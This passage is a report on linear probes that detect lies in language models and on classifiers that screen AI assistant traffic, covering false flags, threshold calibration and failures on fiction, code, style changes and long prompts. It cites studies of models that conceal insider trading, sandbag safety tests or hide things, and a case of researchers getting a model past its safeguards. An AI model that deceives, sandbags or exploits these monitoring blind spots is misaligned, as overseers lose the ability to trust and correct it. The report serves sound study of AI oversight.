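Suppose the activations had only two entries, with averages of (2, 1) for lies and (0, 1) for truths. The direction is then (2, 0), and a constant of −2 puts the boundary halfway between the two averages. An average lie scores 2, which is an 88% probability of being a lie, and an average truth scores −2, or 12%. A short story at (3, 8) scores 4, or 98%. Its second entry is far from the average of 1 for both truths and lies, but the probe gives that entry no weight because the two averages don't differ there.

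A real list has thousands of entries, and the training examples determine a single direction through them. The training doesn't control where stories or programs fall along that direction.

In an example with invented numbers, the logits of unrelated inputs follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. A 95% threshold corresponds to a logit of 2.94, and about 2.5% of the inputs exceed it. About 16% exceed it if the standard deviation is 3, and about 17% if the standard deviation stays at 1.5 but the mean rises to 1.5. The false-flag rate can therefore rise more than sixfold without any change in how well the probe separates truths from lies.

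### Fiction, code and the word "no"

An experiment published on a research forum in 2024 tested how a probe scores ordinary requests. The author trained the probe on facts and lies, using the activations of Mistral-7B, an open model with about 7 billion parameters. The probe recognised new lies well. When the author asked the model for facts or lies about subjects such as the Eiffel Tower, about three quarters of the tokens scored above 0.8 for honesty when the model gave facts and below 0.1 when it gave lies.

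The probe also gave much lower honesty scores to fiction, correct code and correct answers to reasoning problems than to factual writing. Small changes in wording had large effects. A program that printed "do as i say" ten times got a much lower honesty score than one that printed "hello world" ten times. Replacing dollars with an invented currency in a simple subtraction problem also changed the scores.

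Negative answers also caused errors. The probe gave low honesty scores to correct "no" answers to questions such as whether dogs can breathe underwater. When the author supplied the answer to "Do you like dogs?", the probe flagged "No" but not "Yes".

The author interprets the probe as detecting anything other than factual recall. This would explain the difference between the two programs, since the model has probably memorised "hello world", a standard exercise. But it doesn't explain the negative answers, because the model presumably recalls that dogs can't breathe underwater just as it recalls that cats are mammals. It also doesn't explain why opinions mostly didn't trigger the probe, although the author suggests that common opinions may resemble recalled facts. A simpler explanation is that the direction mixes several differences between the training facts and lies, of which recall is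 only one.

The errors also varied by model. In Phi-3, fiction and reasoning had little effect on the probe's scores, but the probe also missed invented answers to unanswerable questions, which it had detected in Mistral. The tests were small, with only 20 requests for fiction, and they compared scores instead of counting flags at a fixed threshold. Natarajan and colleagues later saw a similar problem in Gemma 2 9B, where a standard probe flagged many harmless pieces of fiction.

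To reduce the errors, the author added the openings of stories to the training data and labelled them honest, much as other developers add background examples. Logistic regression then stopped flagging fiction and still separated facts from lies. Two simpler ways of finding the direction failed, probably because the many obvious differences between stories and lies dominated the result. The logistic regression probe still gave low honesty scores to correct code and reasoning, so training on fiction did not help it accept these other kinds of unrelated text.

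### A threshold set on unrelated chat

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, tested probes on Llama 3.3 70B, a model ten times the size of Mistral-7B. The test situations included the model concealing insider trading and deliberately doing badly on a safety test. The probes' AUROC was between 0.96 and 0.999. Studies of lie detectors usually calculate AUROC by comparing deceptive replies with honest ones, so it doesn't measure how the probes respond to stories or code.

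The researchers therefore set the threshold so that only 1% of chat replies unrelated to deception scored above it. At that threshold, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive replies.

Setting the threshold this way directly remedies the problem in the illustration. The operator measures the scores of unrelated replies and moves the threshold accordingly, without needing to know why they score as they do. This requires ordinary replies, which an operator has in abundance, but no retraining or further examples of lies. However, a higher threshold misses more lies. The next table continues the illustration, assuming that the logits of lies have a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 1.5.

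| Logits of unrelated replies | Threshold for 1% false flags | Lies caught |
|---|---|---|
| Mean 0, standard deviation 1.5 | 3.5 | 95% |
| Mean 1.5, standard deviation 1.5 | 5.0 | 75% |
| Mean 0, standard deviation 3 | 7.0 | 26% |

Apollo Research's companion summary, *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025), describes a probe trained on scenes in which a character has a reason to lie. That probe distinguished deceptive replies well from honest ones but poorly from unrelated ones. Another probe used the activations after the researchers had added the question "Was your last response deceptive?" and the answer "No". It separated deceptive replies from unrelated ones almost perfectly.

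The main probe gave far lower scores to unrelated replies, but in the 2024 experiment many unrelated replies looked like lies. The two results don't necessarily conflict, because the main probe's model was larger and its unrelated replies came from Alpaca, a general collection of instructions. Apollo Research suspects that the probe partly detects text *about* deception. For example, it sometimes flagged honest confessions of earlier deception. A threshold that allows 1% false flags on unrelated chat may therefore allow many more on honest replies about fraud or secrets.

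The published catch rate also depended on how the threshold was calibrated. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) found in *Did you lie?* that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores pooled across all the replies, although the probe judges each reply by its average score. When they calibrated on the averages, the share of lies caught in a role-playing test fell from 96% to 73.2%. The original threshold must have been too low for that test, so it would have flagged more than 1% of the unrelated replies.

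Other probes' detection rates fall far more at strict thresholds. In *AgentDecept* (2026), a probe for detecting when AI agents falsify information had an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a threshold that flagged 2% of neutral turns, but only 18.9% when the threshold allowed 1%.

### When the traffic differs from the calibration data

A threshold guarantees its false-flag rate only for replies like the ones used to set it. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* for detectors of jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a model to break its safety rules. They set thresholds to flag 5% of harmless prompts from a curated collection, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe on Llama 2 7B flagged 19.8% of these. A more elaborate detector, tested on four models, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2%, depending on the model.

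Setting the thresholds on real users' prompts gave better control of false flags. It also showed that the detectors missed most examples of some kinds of attack, sometimes despite a high AUROC. The probes in this study classify requests instead of replies, so the error may differ in size for lie detectors. But the cause is the same, and a lie detector calibrated on Alpaca could be similarly miscalibrated for a service whose users mostly write fiction or code.

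An operator can reduce the problem by calibrating the detector's threshold on a recent sample of the service's own replies. The sample may contain a few undetected lies, which would push the threshold up slightly if they score highly. The sample also has to be large, and a new kind of request can make it out of date.

Even if a lie detector's threshold correctly limits false flags to 1% of honest replies, most of its flags will be false when far fewer than 1% of replies are lies. Most flags on the chess comments were false for the same reason.

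### Signals that accompany lies

Several experiments from 2026 suggest that the direction often measures something other than lying, which calibration doesn't change. Kumar (2026), in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, trained probes on four sizes of Gemma 3 that had been told to answer factual questions either honestly or falsely. In 29% to 41% of the supposedly deceptive examples, the model may have given the correct answer anyway. On the two sizes compared, the probes detected these examples as well as the real lies, with an AUROC of at least 0.998 for both. They had apparently learned to detect the instruction to lie. Such a probe could flag a truthful reply when the user had asked for a lie.

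Kumar also tested whether the probes merely measured the language model's uncertainty about the next word. Removing the part of the score that entropy could predict lowered the AUROC by at most 0.004, so the probes were measuring more than this uncertainty.

Changes of style had a much larger effect. When Kumar told the 27-billion-parameter model to write in one of eight styles, such as that of a pirate or a robot, the average AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.485, which is no better than chance. The averages for the smaller models were higher, between 0.609 and 0.759. After Kumar added four of the styles to the training data, the AUROC on the other four was 0.983 for the largest model.

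Kumar concludes that narrow training data caused the failure, but most of the improvement in the second experiment seems to have come from a change of layer. That experiment took activations from layer 34 instead of layer 27, and at layer 34 a probe trained without any extra styles already had an AUROC of 0.921 on the same four. The extra styles still helped, but a developer who had tested only layer 27 might have greatly overestimated their effect.

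von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, looked for other signals that usually accompany the truth. Language models are trained to follow instructions and to be honest, so a probe may confuse obedience with honesty. In one test, the model had to put the answer to a sum in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes had an AUROC below 0.4, so they usually rated the obedient wrong answer as more truthful.

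The researchers then built a probe whose training data included questions that the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so a true answer disobeyed the instruction. The new probe had a perfect AUROC on the bracket test, but its training was designed to remove that confusion. A separate test with role-played characters, such as a flat-earther and a medieval physician, is better evidence. When true and false answers both followed the same character description, the new probe scored 0.976 on Llama 3.3 70B, while one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probes scored 0.438.

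This study counts a flat-earther's claims as lies because they contradict what the model says by default and could mislead users. The 2024 experiment treated fiction as something a lie detector should ignore. These two approaches conflict when a fictional character claims that the Earth is flat. An operator has to decide whether such a reply is a lie before anyone can say whether flagging it is an error.

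### From one kind of lie to another

Kumar also trained probes on one collection of deceptive replies and tested them on others. The collections contained false answers to factual questions, role-played deception, and answers from MASK, a benchmark in which a model contradicts its beliefs under pressure. The table gives AUROCs for the 27-billion-parameter model.

| Training data | Tested on factual questions | Tested on role-play | Tested on MASK |
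|---|---|---|---|
| Factual questions | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| Role-play | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.22 |
| MASK | 0.40 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.15 means that honest replies usually scored higher than deceptive ones. Reversing the scores would give 0.85, but an operator would need labelled examples of the new kind of lie to know that the scores needed reversing. An independent test on five models with 1 to 9 billion parameters found the same problem, with an average AUROC of 0.88 to 0.91 on new examples from the training collection but 0.47 on other collections.

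Studies disagree about whether larger models make transfer easier. In Kumar's experiments, the gap between familiar and unfamiliar collections was wider at 27 billion parameters than at 12 billion. But *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that scale may explain why its best probe reached only 0.706 on a role-playing test where Apollo Research's probe on Llama 3.3 70B had reached 0.964. Cooney and colleagues tested 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters and found that detectors did better on more capable ones. However, they tested only lies that a prompt induced and measured capability instead of size, and Kumar studied a single model family, so neither result settles the question.

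Lies were harder to detect in models trained to conceal something. When Cooney and colleagues applied Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' method to such models, the median balanced accuracy over lies and honest replies fell from 0.85 to 0.52, barely above chance. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) reports highly effective probes in the same kind of setting. These probes were more complex and were trained on 163,016 varied transcripts.

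### Choosing the training examples

Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the paired instructions matters more than the facts that follow them. Across the 2,000 probes they trained on Gemma 2 9B, the instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in AUROC, the choice of facts 2.5% and the choice of layer 2.7%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%.

The researchers then wrote instructions for 16 kinds of deception, including bluffing, evasion and concealment. Across ten test collections, the standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.689, and the best single alternative had 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each collection gave 0.797, but this figure is optimistic because the researchers chose each probe after seeing the results. In a fairer test on artificial examples of each kind of deception, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of the 16 kinds.

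When Cooney and colleagues trained probes on the more varied instructions from this project, median balanced accuracy across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. The effect differed even between closely related models, with accuracy rising from 0.84 to 0.92 for Qwen 3.6 27B and falling from 0.95 to 0.82 for Qwen 3.5 27B. The two studies are compatible if the benefit comes from matching a probe to a known kind of lie, since Cooney and colleagues used a broad mixture. However, if 16 matched probes are run together, each can add its own false flags.

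How many examples a probe needs depends on how well training on one kind of example generalizes to other kinds. In *Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs*, Checkervarty (2026) trained probes on Gemma 3 27B to detect high-stakes situations, harmful replies and replies that followed the user's instruction, using between 10 and 590 conversations written by other language models. Cutting the conversations from 590 to 80 lowered the AUROC by a few hundredths for the high-stakes and harmful probes, but by up to 0.21 for the instruction probe, which needed at least 350 conversations.

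For all three probes, about 7 to 11 examples of one kind of conversation typically gave half of the possible improvement on that kind. But the instruction probe transferred poorly between kinds. When trained on one kind of real conversation and tested on the others, it had an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.87 for the high-stakes probe.

Lying was not one of the three concepts, but the poor transfer between Kumar's collections suggests that lying is more like following instructions. If so, a developer should collect a few examples of many kinds of lie before collecting more of any one kind. The 2024 experiment suggests that unrelated text should be varied too, since training the probe on stories did not help it with code. Developers of production probes at Google have also found that they need varied training data.

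Real lies may be too rare to collect in any variety, but replies without lies are plentiful. Tyagi and Heimersheim tested whether adding many more examples of the common class can make up for the shortage. They trained honesty probes on Llama 3.3 70B with 340 honest replies from MASK, and spam probes on Gemma 2 9B with 1,750 ordinary emails. With 1 to 10 examples of the rare class, the best probes had a higher average AUROC than with equal numbers of both classes, by 0.055 for honesty and 0.045 for spam. At a false-flag rate of 1%, the honesty probes caught 3.4 percentage points more lies, and the spam probes caught 9.3 points more spam.

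The AUROC gain almost disappeared with 50 to 150 rare examples. On text messages, which the spam probes had not seen in training, the extra emails reduced the share of spam caught by 3.1 points with 1 to 10 rare examples and by 5.9 points with 50 to 150. The additional replies for the honesty probes were on-axis because they were honest answers from the same benchmark. To reduce false flags on fiction and code, a developer would need to add fiction and code replies instead.

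## Classifiers that screen the traffic of AI assistants

Companies that run AI assistants use classifiers to find the few users who want help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Each classifier is built to detect one kind of dangerous request but runs on every conversation, including those about recipes, spreadsheets and holiday plans. Because dangerous requests are so rare, most flags can be false even if the false-flag rate is tiny, as in the search for a rare language on the web.

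### Google's probes for cyberattack requests

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that Google DeepMind developed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read the activations of Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Flash as it processes a user's prompt. The model computes these activations anyway, so a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model check the prompt. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on Gemini.

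The researchers tested two kinds of harmless prompt. "Overtriggering" prompts, such as ordinary chat and coding requests, are unrelated to security and therefore off-axis. "Hard negatives", such as a question about how the 2017 Equifax breach happened, are about security.

The researchers compared probes using a weighted average of error rates, with weights of 50 for false flags on unrelated prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false flags on hard negatives. One percentage point of false flags on unrelated prompts therefore counted as much as ten points of missed attacks. They set each probe's threshold to minimise this average on validation data, which contained no hard negatives.

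The weights apply to rates, and one percentage point of false flags counts as much as ten points of missed attacks. When attacks are rare, this makes a single missed attack much worse than a single false flag. If 1,000 of 100 million conversations are attacks, one percentage point of false flags is about a million harmless conversations, and ten points of missed attacks is 100 attacks. One missed attack then counts as much as 10,000 false flags.

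Unrelated prompts need a heavy weight because there are so many of them. The probe the researchers selected for further tests wrongly flagged 6.7% of short hard negatives and only 0.7% of short unrelated prompts. But if one harmless conversation in 100 is about security, the unrelated ones produce about 90% of the false flags.

### Long prompts

Kramár and colleagues trained most of their probes only on short prompts, because including long ones raised the cost of training 22-fold. In use, a prompt can contain several entire codebases, and the harmless long prompts in the test averaged more than 900,000 tokens. A probe scores every token and then combines the scores, and some rules for combining them work on short prompts but fail on long ones.

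One way to combine a probe's token scores is to average them. Suppose an attack request has 100 tokens that each score 10, and all the surrounding tokens score −2. The average is 4 in a prompt of 200 tokens but almost exactly −2 in one of 900,000, so the probe misses the attack in the longer prompt.

Another rule is to take the highest score, which finds the attack in a prompt of any length, but a single stray high score can cause a false flag. If one harmless token in a million has such a score, a 500-token prompt has a 0.05% chance of containing at least one, and a 900,000-token prompt has a 59% chance.

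The selected probe takes a weighted average over every run of ten consecutive tokens and uses the highest average. This reduces the influence of a stray token, but a short attack still stands out. The table compares the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to act as a classifier and with other probes, including one designed by AlphaEvolve, Google's system for automated program search.

| Classifier | False flags, short unrelated | False flags, long unrelated | Missed short attacks | Missed long attacks |
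|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 1.05% | 0.5% | 13.7% | 99.1% |
| Average with learned weights | 0.3% | 0.0% | 10.0% | 87.9% |
| Highest-scoring tokens | 1.12% | 82.1% | 9.5% | 0.0% |
| Highest ten-token average (selected) | 0.7% | 1.23% | 8.6% | 3.0% |
| AlphaEvolve's design | 0.1% | 1.72% | 9.7% | 4.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.3% | 0.7% | 8.6% | 6.1% |

The probe that used the highest-scoring tokens looked acceptable on short prompts but flagged 82% of the long harmless ones. A smaller version of the same design flagged 7.8%. A developer who tested only short prompts would not have foreseen either result. Training on long prompts also solved the problem. A probe with learned weights then flagged 1.17% of the long harmless prompts and missed 1.3% of the long attacks.

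Conversations with several turns remained difficult. The selected probe wrongly flagged 11.5% of the harmless ones about security and missed 26% of the ones that gradually turned into attacks. No probe was best on every kind of input.

### A cheap probe and a second check

With a false-positive rate of 0.7%, the selected probe would wrongly flag about 700,000 of 100 million short unrelated prompts. Kramár and colleagues therefore combined it with a language model. The probe classifies an input alone when its score is very low or very high, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies the rest. Sending about 8% of inputs to Flash gave a lower weighted error than either classifier alone, although the margins of error were wide.

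This arrangement relies on the probe's extreme scores being right, because an unrelated prompt that happens to score very high is flagged without a second check. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses a design that avoids this. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which the probe passes every suspicious exchange to a separate classifier. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's logit plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If the probe gives 4 and the classifier −6, the result is −0.5, so the classifier can override a high score from the probe.

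A second check can remove most false flags. Suppose again that 1,000 of 100 million conversations are dangerous, and that a probe catches 95% of them and flags 0.1% of the harmless ones. A second check then keeps 95% of the true flags and 1% of the false ones.

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the probe | 950 | about 100,000 | 0.9% |
| After the second check | about 900 | about 1,000 | 47% |

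The 1% in this calculation is the second check's error rate on harmless conversations that the probe has already flagged. A developer who measures the rate on ordinary traffic has to assume that the second check is no more likely to wrongly flag these conversations than other harmless ones.

That assumption is often doubtful. Both stages could wrongly flag a history student's question about how a computer worm spread. If the second check keeps 20% of the probe's false flags, 20,000 remain and precision is only 4%. If it wrongly flags all the same conversations as the probe, all 100,000 remain. Shared errors are less harmful for dangerous conversations, because a second check that misses only attacks the probe also missed removes none of the 950 true flags.

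Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe agreed less with a separate classifier than two separate classifiers agreed with each other. This suggests that the errors of a probe and a text classifier are more independent than those of two text classifiers. But the comparison used attempts to obtain dangerous information, so it is only indirect evidence about errors on harmless conversations.

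The probe escalated about 5.5% of live traffic to the second stage, which cleared most of it. The whole system flagged 0.05% of live traffic, or roughly one in 110 of the escalated exchanges.

OpenAI's systems start with a topic filter, according to Cunningham and colleagues. For biological threats, the filter checks only whether a conversation is related to biology, and a second classifier that uses more compute then judges the danger. This filter is the separate relevance check described at the start of the report. It can flag every homework question about cells without any being blocked, as long as the second classifier judges them correctly.

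### Published rates on live traffic

AI companies usually publish the share of traffic that their classifiers flag. To measure the false-flag rate, someone would have to label the flagged conversations. When dangerous requests are very rare, however, the two rates are almost equal.

The next table includes Anthropic's figures from *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) and from Cunningham and colleagues. Its other figures are about Claude Fable 5, a model Anthropic released in June 2026. They come from Nolan's *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* (2026) and from the original documentation quoted in Willison's *10th June 2026* (2026).

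| Screen | What the company counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| First Constitutional Classifiers | Extra refusals in 5,000 sampled conversations | 0.38% |
| Two-stage version, December 2025 | Queries flagged for refusal | 0.05% |
| Fable 5, safeguard against building rival AI models | Traffic affected (estimate) | about 0.03% |
| Fable 5, all classifiers | Sessions in which a weaker model answered at least once | at most 5% |

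The fall from 0.38% to 0.05% isn't mainly due to the second stage. Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design refused only 0.073% of live traffic. A single large classifier that read each answer together with the question refused 0.038%, less than the final two-stage system. Using two stages mainly saved computing power. The final system needed 3.5% as much as the older design, while the single large classifier needed 150%.

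The researchers had set the thresholds of the older design and the single classifier to flag 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Both flagged a smaller share of live traffic. Tehabsim and colleagues' jailbreak detectors flagged more than intended, so thresholds calibrated on a public collection can produce either too few flags or too many.

Even a flag rate of 0.05% means 50,000 flags per 100 million queries. If 1,000 of those queries were dangerous and the system caught them all, 98% of the flags would still be false. The actual share is unknown because Anthropic has not published how many flagged queries were dangerous.

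The 5% for Fable 5 is a share of sessions, and a session can contain many requests, so it can't be compared directly with the 0.05%. If a session has 20 requests and each has an independent 0.26% chance of being flagged, about 5% of sessions have at least one flag. The Hacker News (2026) points out that the 5% includes correct flags, so it is an upper limit on the disruption from false flags.

Other companies have published less. OpenAI writes in *Cyber Safety* that it expects its cybersecurity monitors to affect "a very small portion" of traffic to GPT-5.3-Codex, but it gives no number. Kramár and colleagues report test results but no rate for live Gemini traffic.

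### The wide safety margin of Claude Fable 5

Fable 5 has the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5 but adds extra classifiers. Anthropic offers Mythos 5 only to vetted partners. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), a probe screens all traffic for cyberattack requests, and a language model helps decide the suspicious cases. Other classifiers cover biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and work on rival AI models. At launch, Anthropic's apps sent flagged requests to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 and notified the user.

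Anthropic chose broad coverage over precision so it could release Fable 5 sooner. It deliberately blocked almost all biology queries, as it explains in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). During launch week, even the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to the weaker model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*.

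*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, a small anonymous test, put 120 harmless multiple-choice questions to Fable 5, 15 from each of eight subjects. The classifiers blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology, including one about natural selection in giraffes, as well as 11 on virology, 9 on chemistry and 8 on medicine. They blocked none of the 60 on mathematics, philosophy, econometrics and computer security.

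The overall rate of 36% is a poor guide to ordinary traffic, because the author chose half of the subjects for their closeness to biology or chemistry. Zero flags in 45 questions is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 6%. But the contrast between subjects is large enough to show that the biology classifier was acting much like a topic filter without an accurate second stage. A question about giraffes, for example, is about biology but plainly wouldn't help anyone make a weapon.

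In August 2026, Anthropic retrained the biology classifier with more detailed rules about harmless uses. This cut biology-related switches to a weaker model by about 85% in the company's tests. If the new version still catches every dangerous request the old one caught, at least 85% of the old flags were unnecessary. Anthropic checked that the new version generally still triggers on harmful requests and on research with both good and bad uses, but did not publish a miss rate.

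By contrast, a version of the cybersecurity classifier introduced in July flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported that Fable 5.1 was released in September. That model has fewer false flags than Fable 5 had at launch, but Anthropic says its safeguards are still more likely to trigger than those of the less capable Claude Opus 5.

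### What happens after a flag

The harm from a false flag depends on the system's response. The table lists possible responses, roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

| Response | Cost to a wrongly flagged user |
|---|---|
| Record the flag | No interruption, but some loss of privacy if the company keeps the conversation |
| Run a second automatic check | A short delay at most |
| Send the conversation to a human reviewer | A stranger reads it, and the answer is late if the system waits |
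| Answer with a weaker model | Possibly a worse answer |
| Refuse | No answer, and an automated task may stop |
| Restrict the whole account | Worse service even on unrelated requests |

Recording and reviewing flags affects users little, but neither can take back an answer that has already been sent. Review also takes a lot of time. At five minutes per flag, reading the 1,900 flags left after the second check in the earlier example would take about 160 hours, and reading the 101,000 flags from the probe alone would take about 8,400 hours.

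Sending a flagged request to a weaker model usually hurts the user much less than refusing it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, and the pass rate on tasks diverted to Opus 4.8 was 17.6%. The overall rate of 22.0% implies that the classifiers diverted about 15% of tasks. If the system had refused those tasks instead, the overall rate would have been about 19%.

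The same classifier can produce different responses in different products. At launch, Anthropic's interface for developers blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, and developers had to set up a weaker model themselves. In the anonymous test, which used Anthropic's coding tool, a block appeared as an error that could halt a larger automated job.

Users can correct or work around a false flag only if they know about it. Anthropic originally didn't tell users when Fable 5's safeguard against building rival AI models reduced the quality of their answers. According to a statement quoted by Willison, the company had hoped to avoid many false flags by hiding the safeguard, because a hidden safeguard could have a narrower target. After strong criticism, it made the safeguard visible and switched flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it had made "the wrong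 tradeoff" and that users might see more false flags while it refined the classifiers.

After several flags, OpenAI may send all of an account's requests to a weaker model (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*). A security engineer whose normal work resembles an attack is more likely to reach that point through false flags than someone who asks about recipes. False flags can also cost users money. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers blocked before the model answered. These were in the categories where Anthropic said false flags were rarest.

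### Missed attacks and blocked work

The case for a low threshold is that one missed request could contribute to a catastrophe. If a miss is 10,000 times as bad as a false flag, the rule from the start of the report is to flag any conversation with more than about a 0.01% chance of being dangerous. Most flags will then be false, even if the threshold is exactly right. If switching a wrongly flagged user to a weaker model does a tenth as much harm as refusing them, the threshold for switching can be ten times lower.

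A probe's score doesn't give this probability unless it is calibrated on the actual traffic, and the ratio of 10,000 is a judgement. Anthropic argues that misuse of biology could be catastrophic and that waiting for more precise classifiers would have delayed Fable 5 by weeks or months. Users in other fields got a better model in the meantime, and most biology users got answers from the model they would have used anyway.

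Misses can also harm the company. In June 2026, the US government applied export controls to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards. Anthropic withdrew both models for more than two weeks, although its tests showed that weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities. In response, Anthropic introduced the more sensitive cybersecurity classifier in July.

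One argument for a higher threshold is that the blocked work can itself prevent harm. Developers of live vaccines have to grow the pathogens they want to protect people from, and software companies look for vulnerabilities to fix them. Anthropic acknowledged that even after the August update, Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. These blocks mainly affect particular professions, so a low average flag rate can hide their effect.

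No threshold can separate two users who send the same request for different purposes. Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups, from prohibited uses such as making ransomware to harmless ones such as debugging. The difficult middle groups include testing a network for weaknesses, which is legitimate if the owner has authorised it and criminal otherwise. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore offer some security professionals less restricted access through special programmes. These programmes use information about the user that is not in the text, much as Dent and colleagues propose using a page's source to identify its language.
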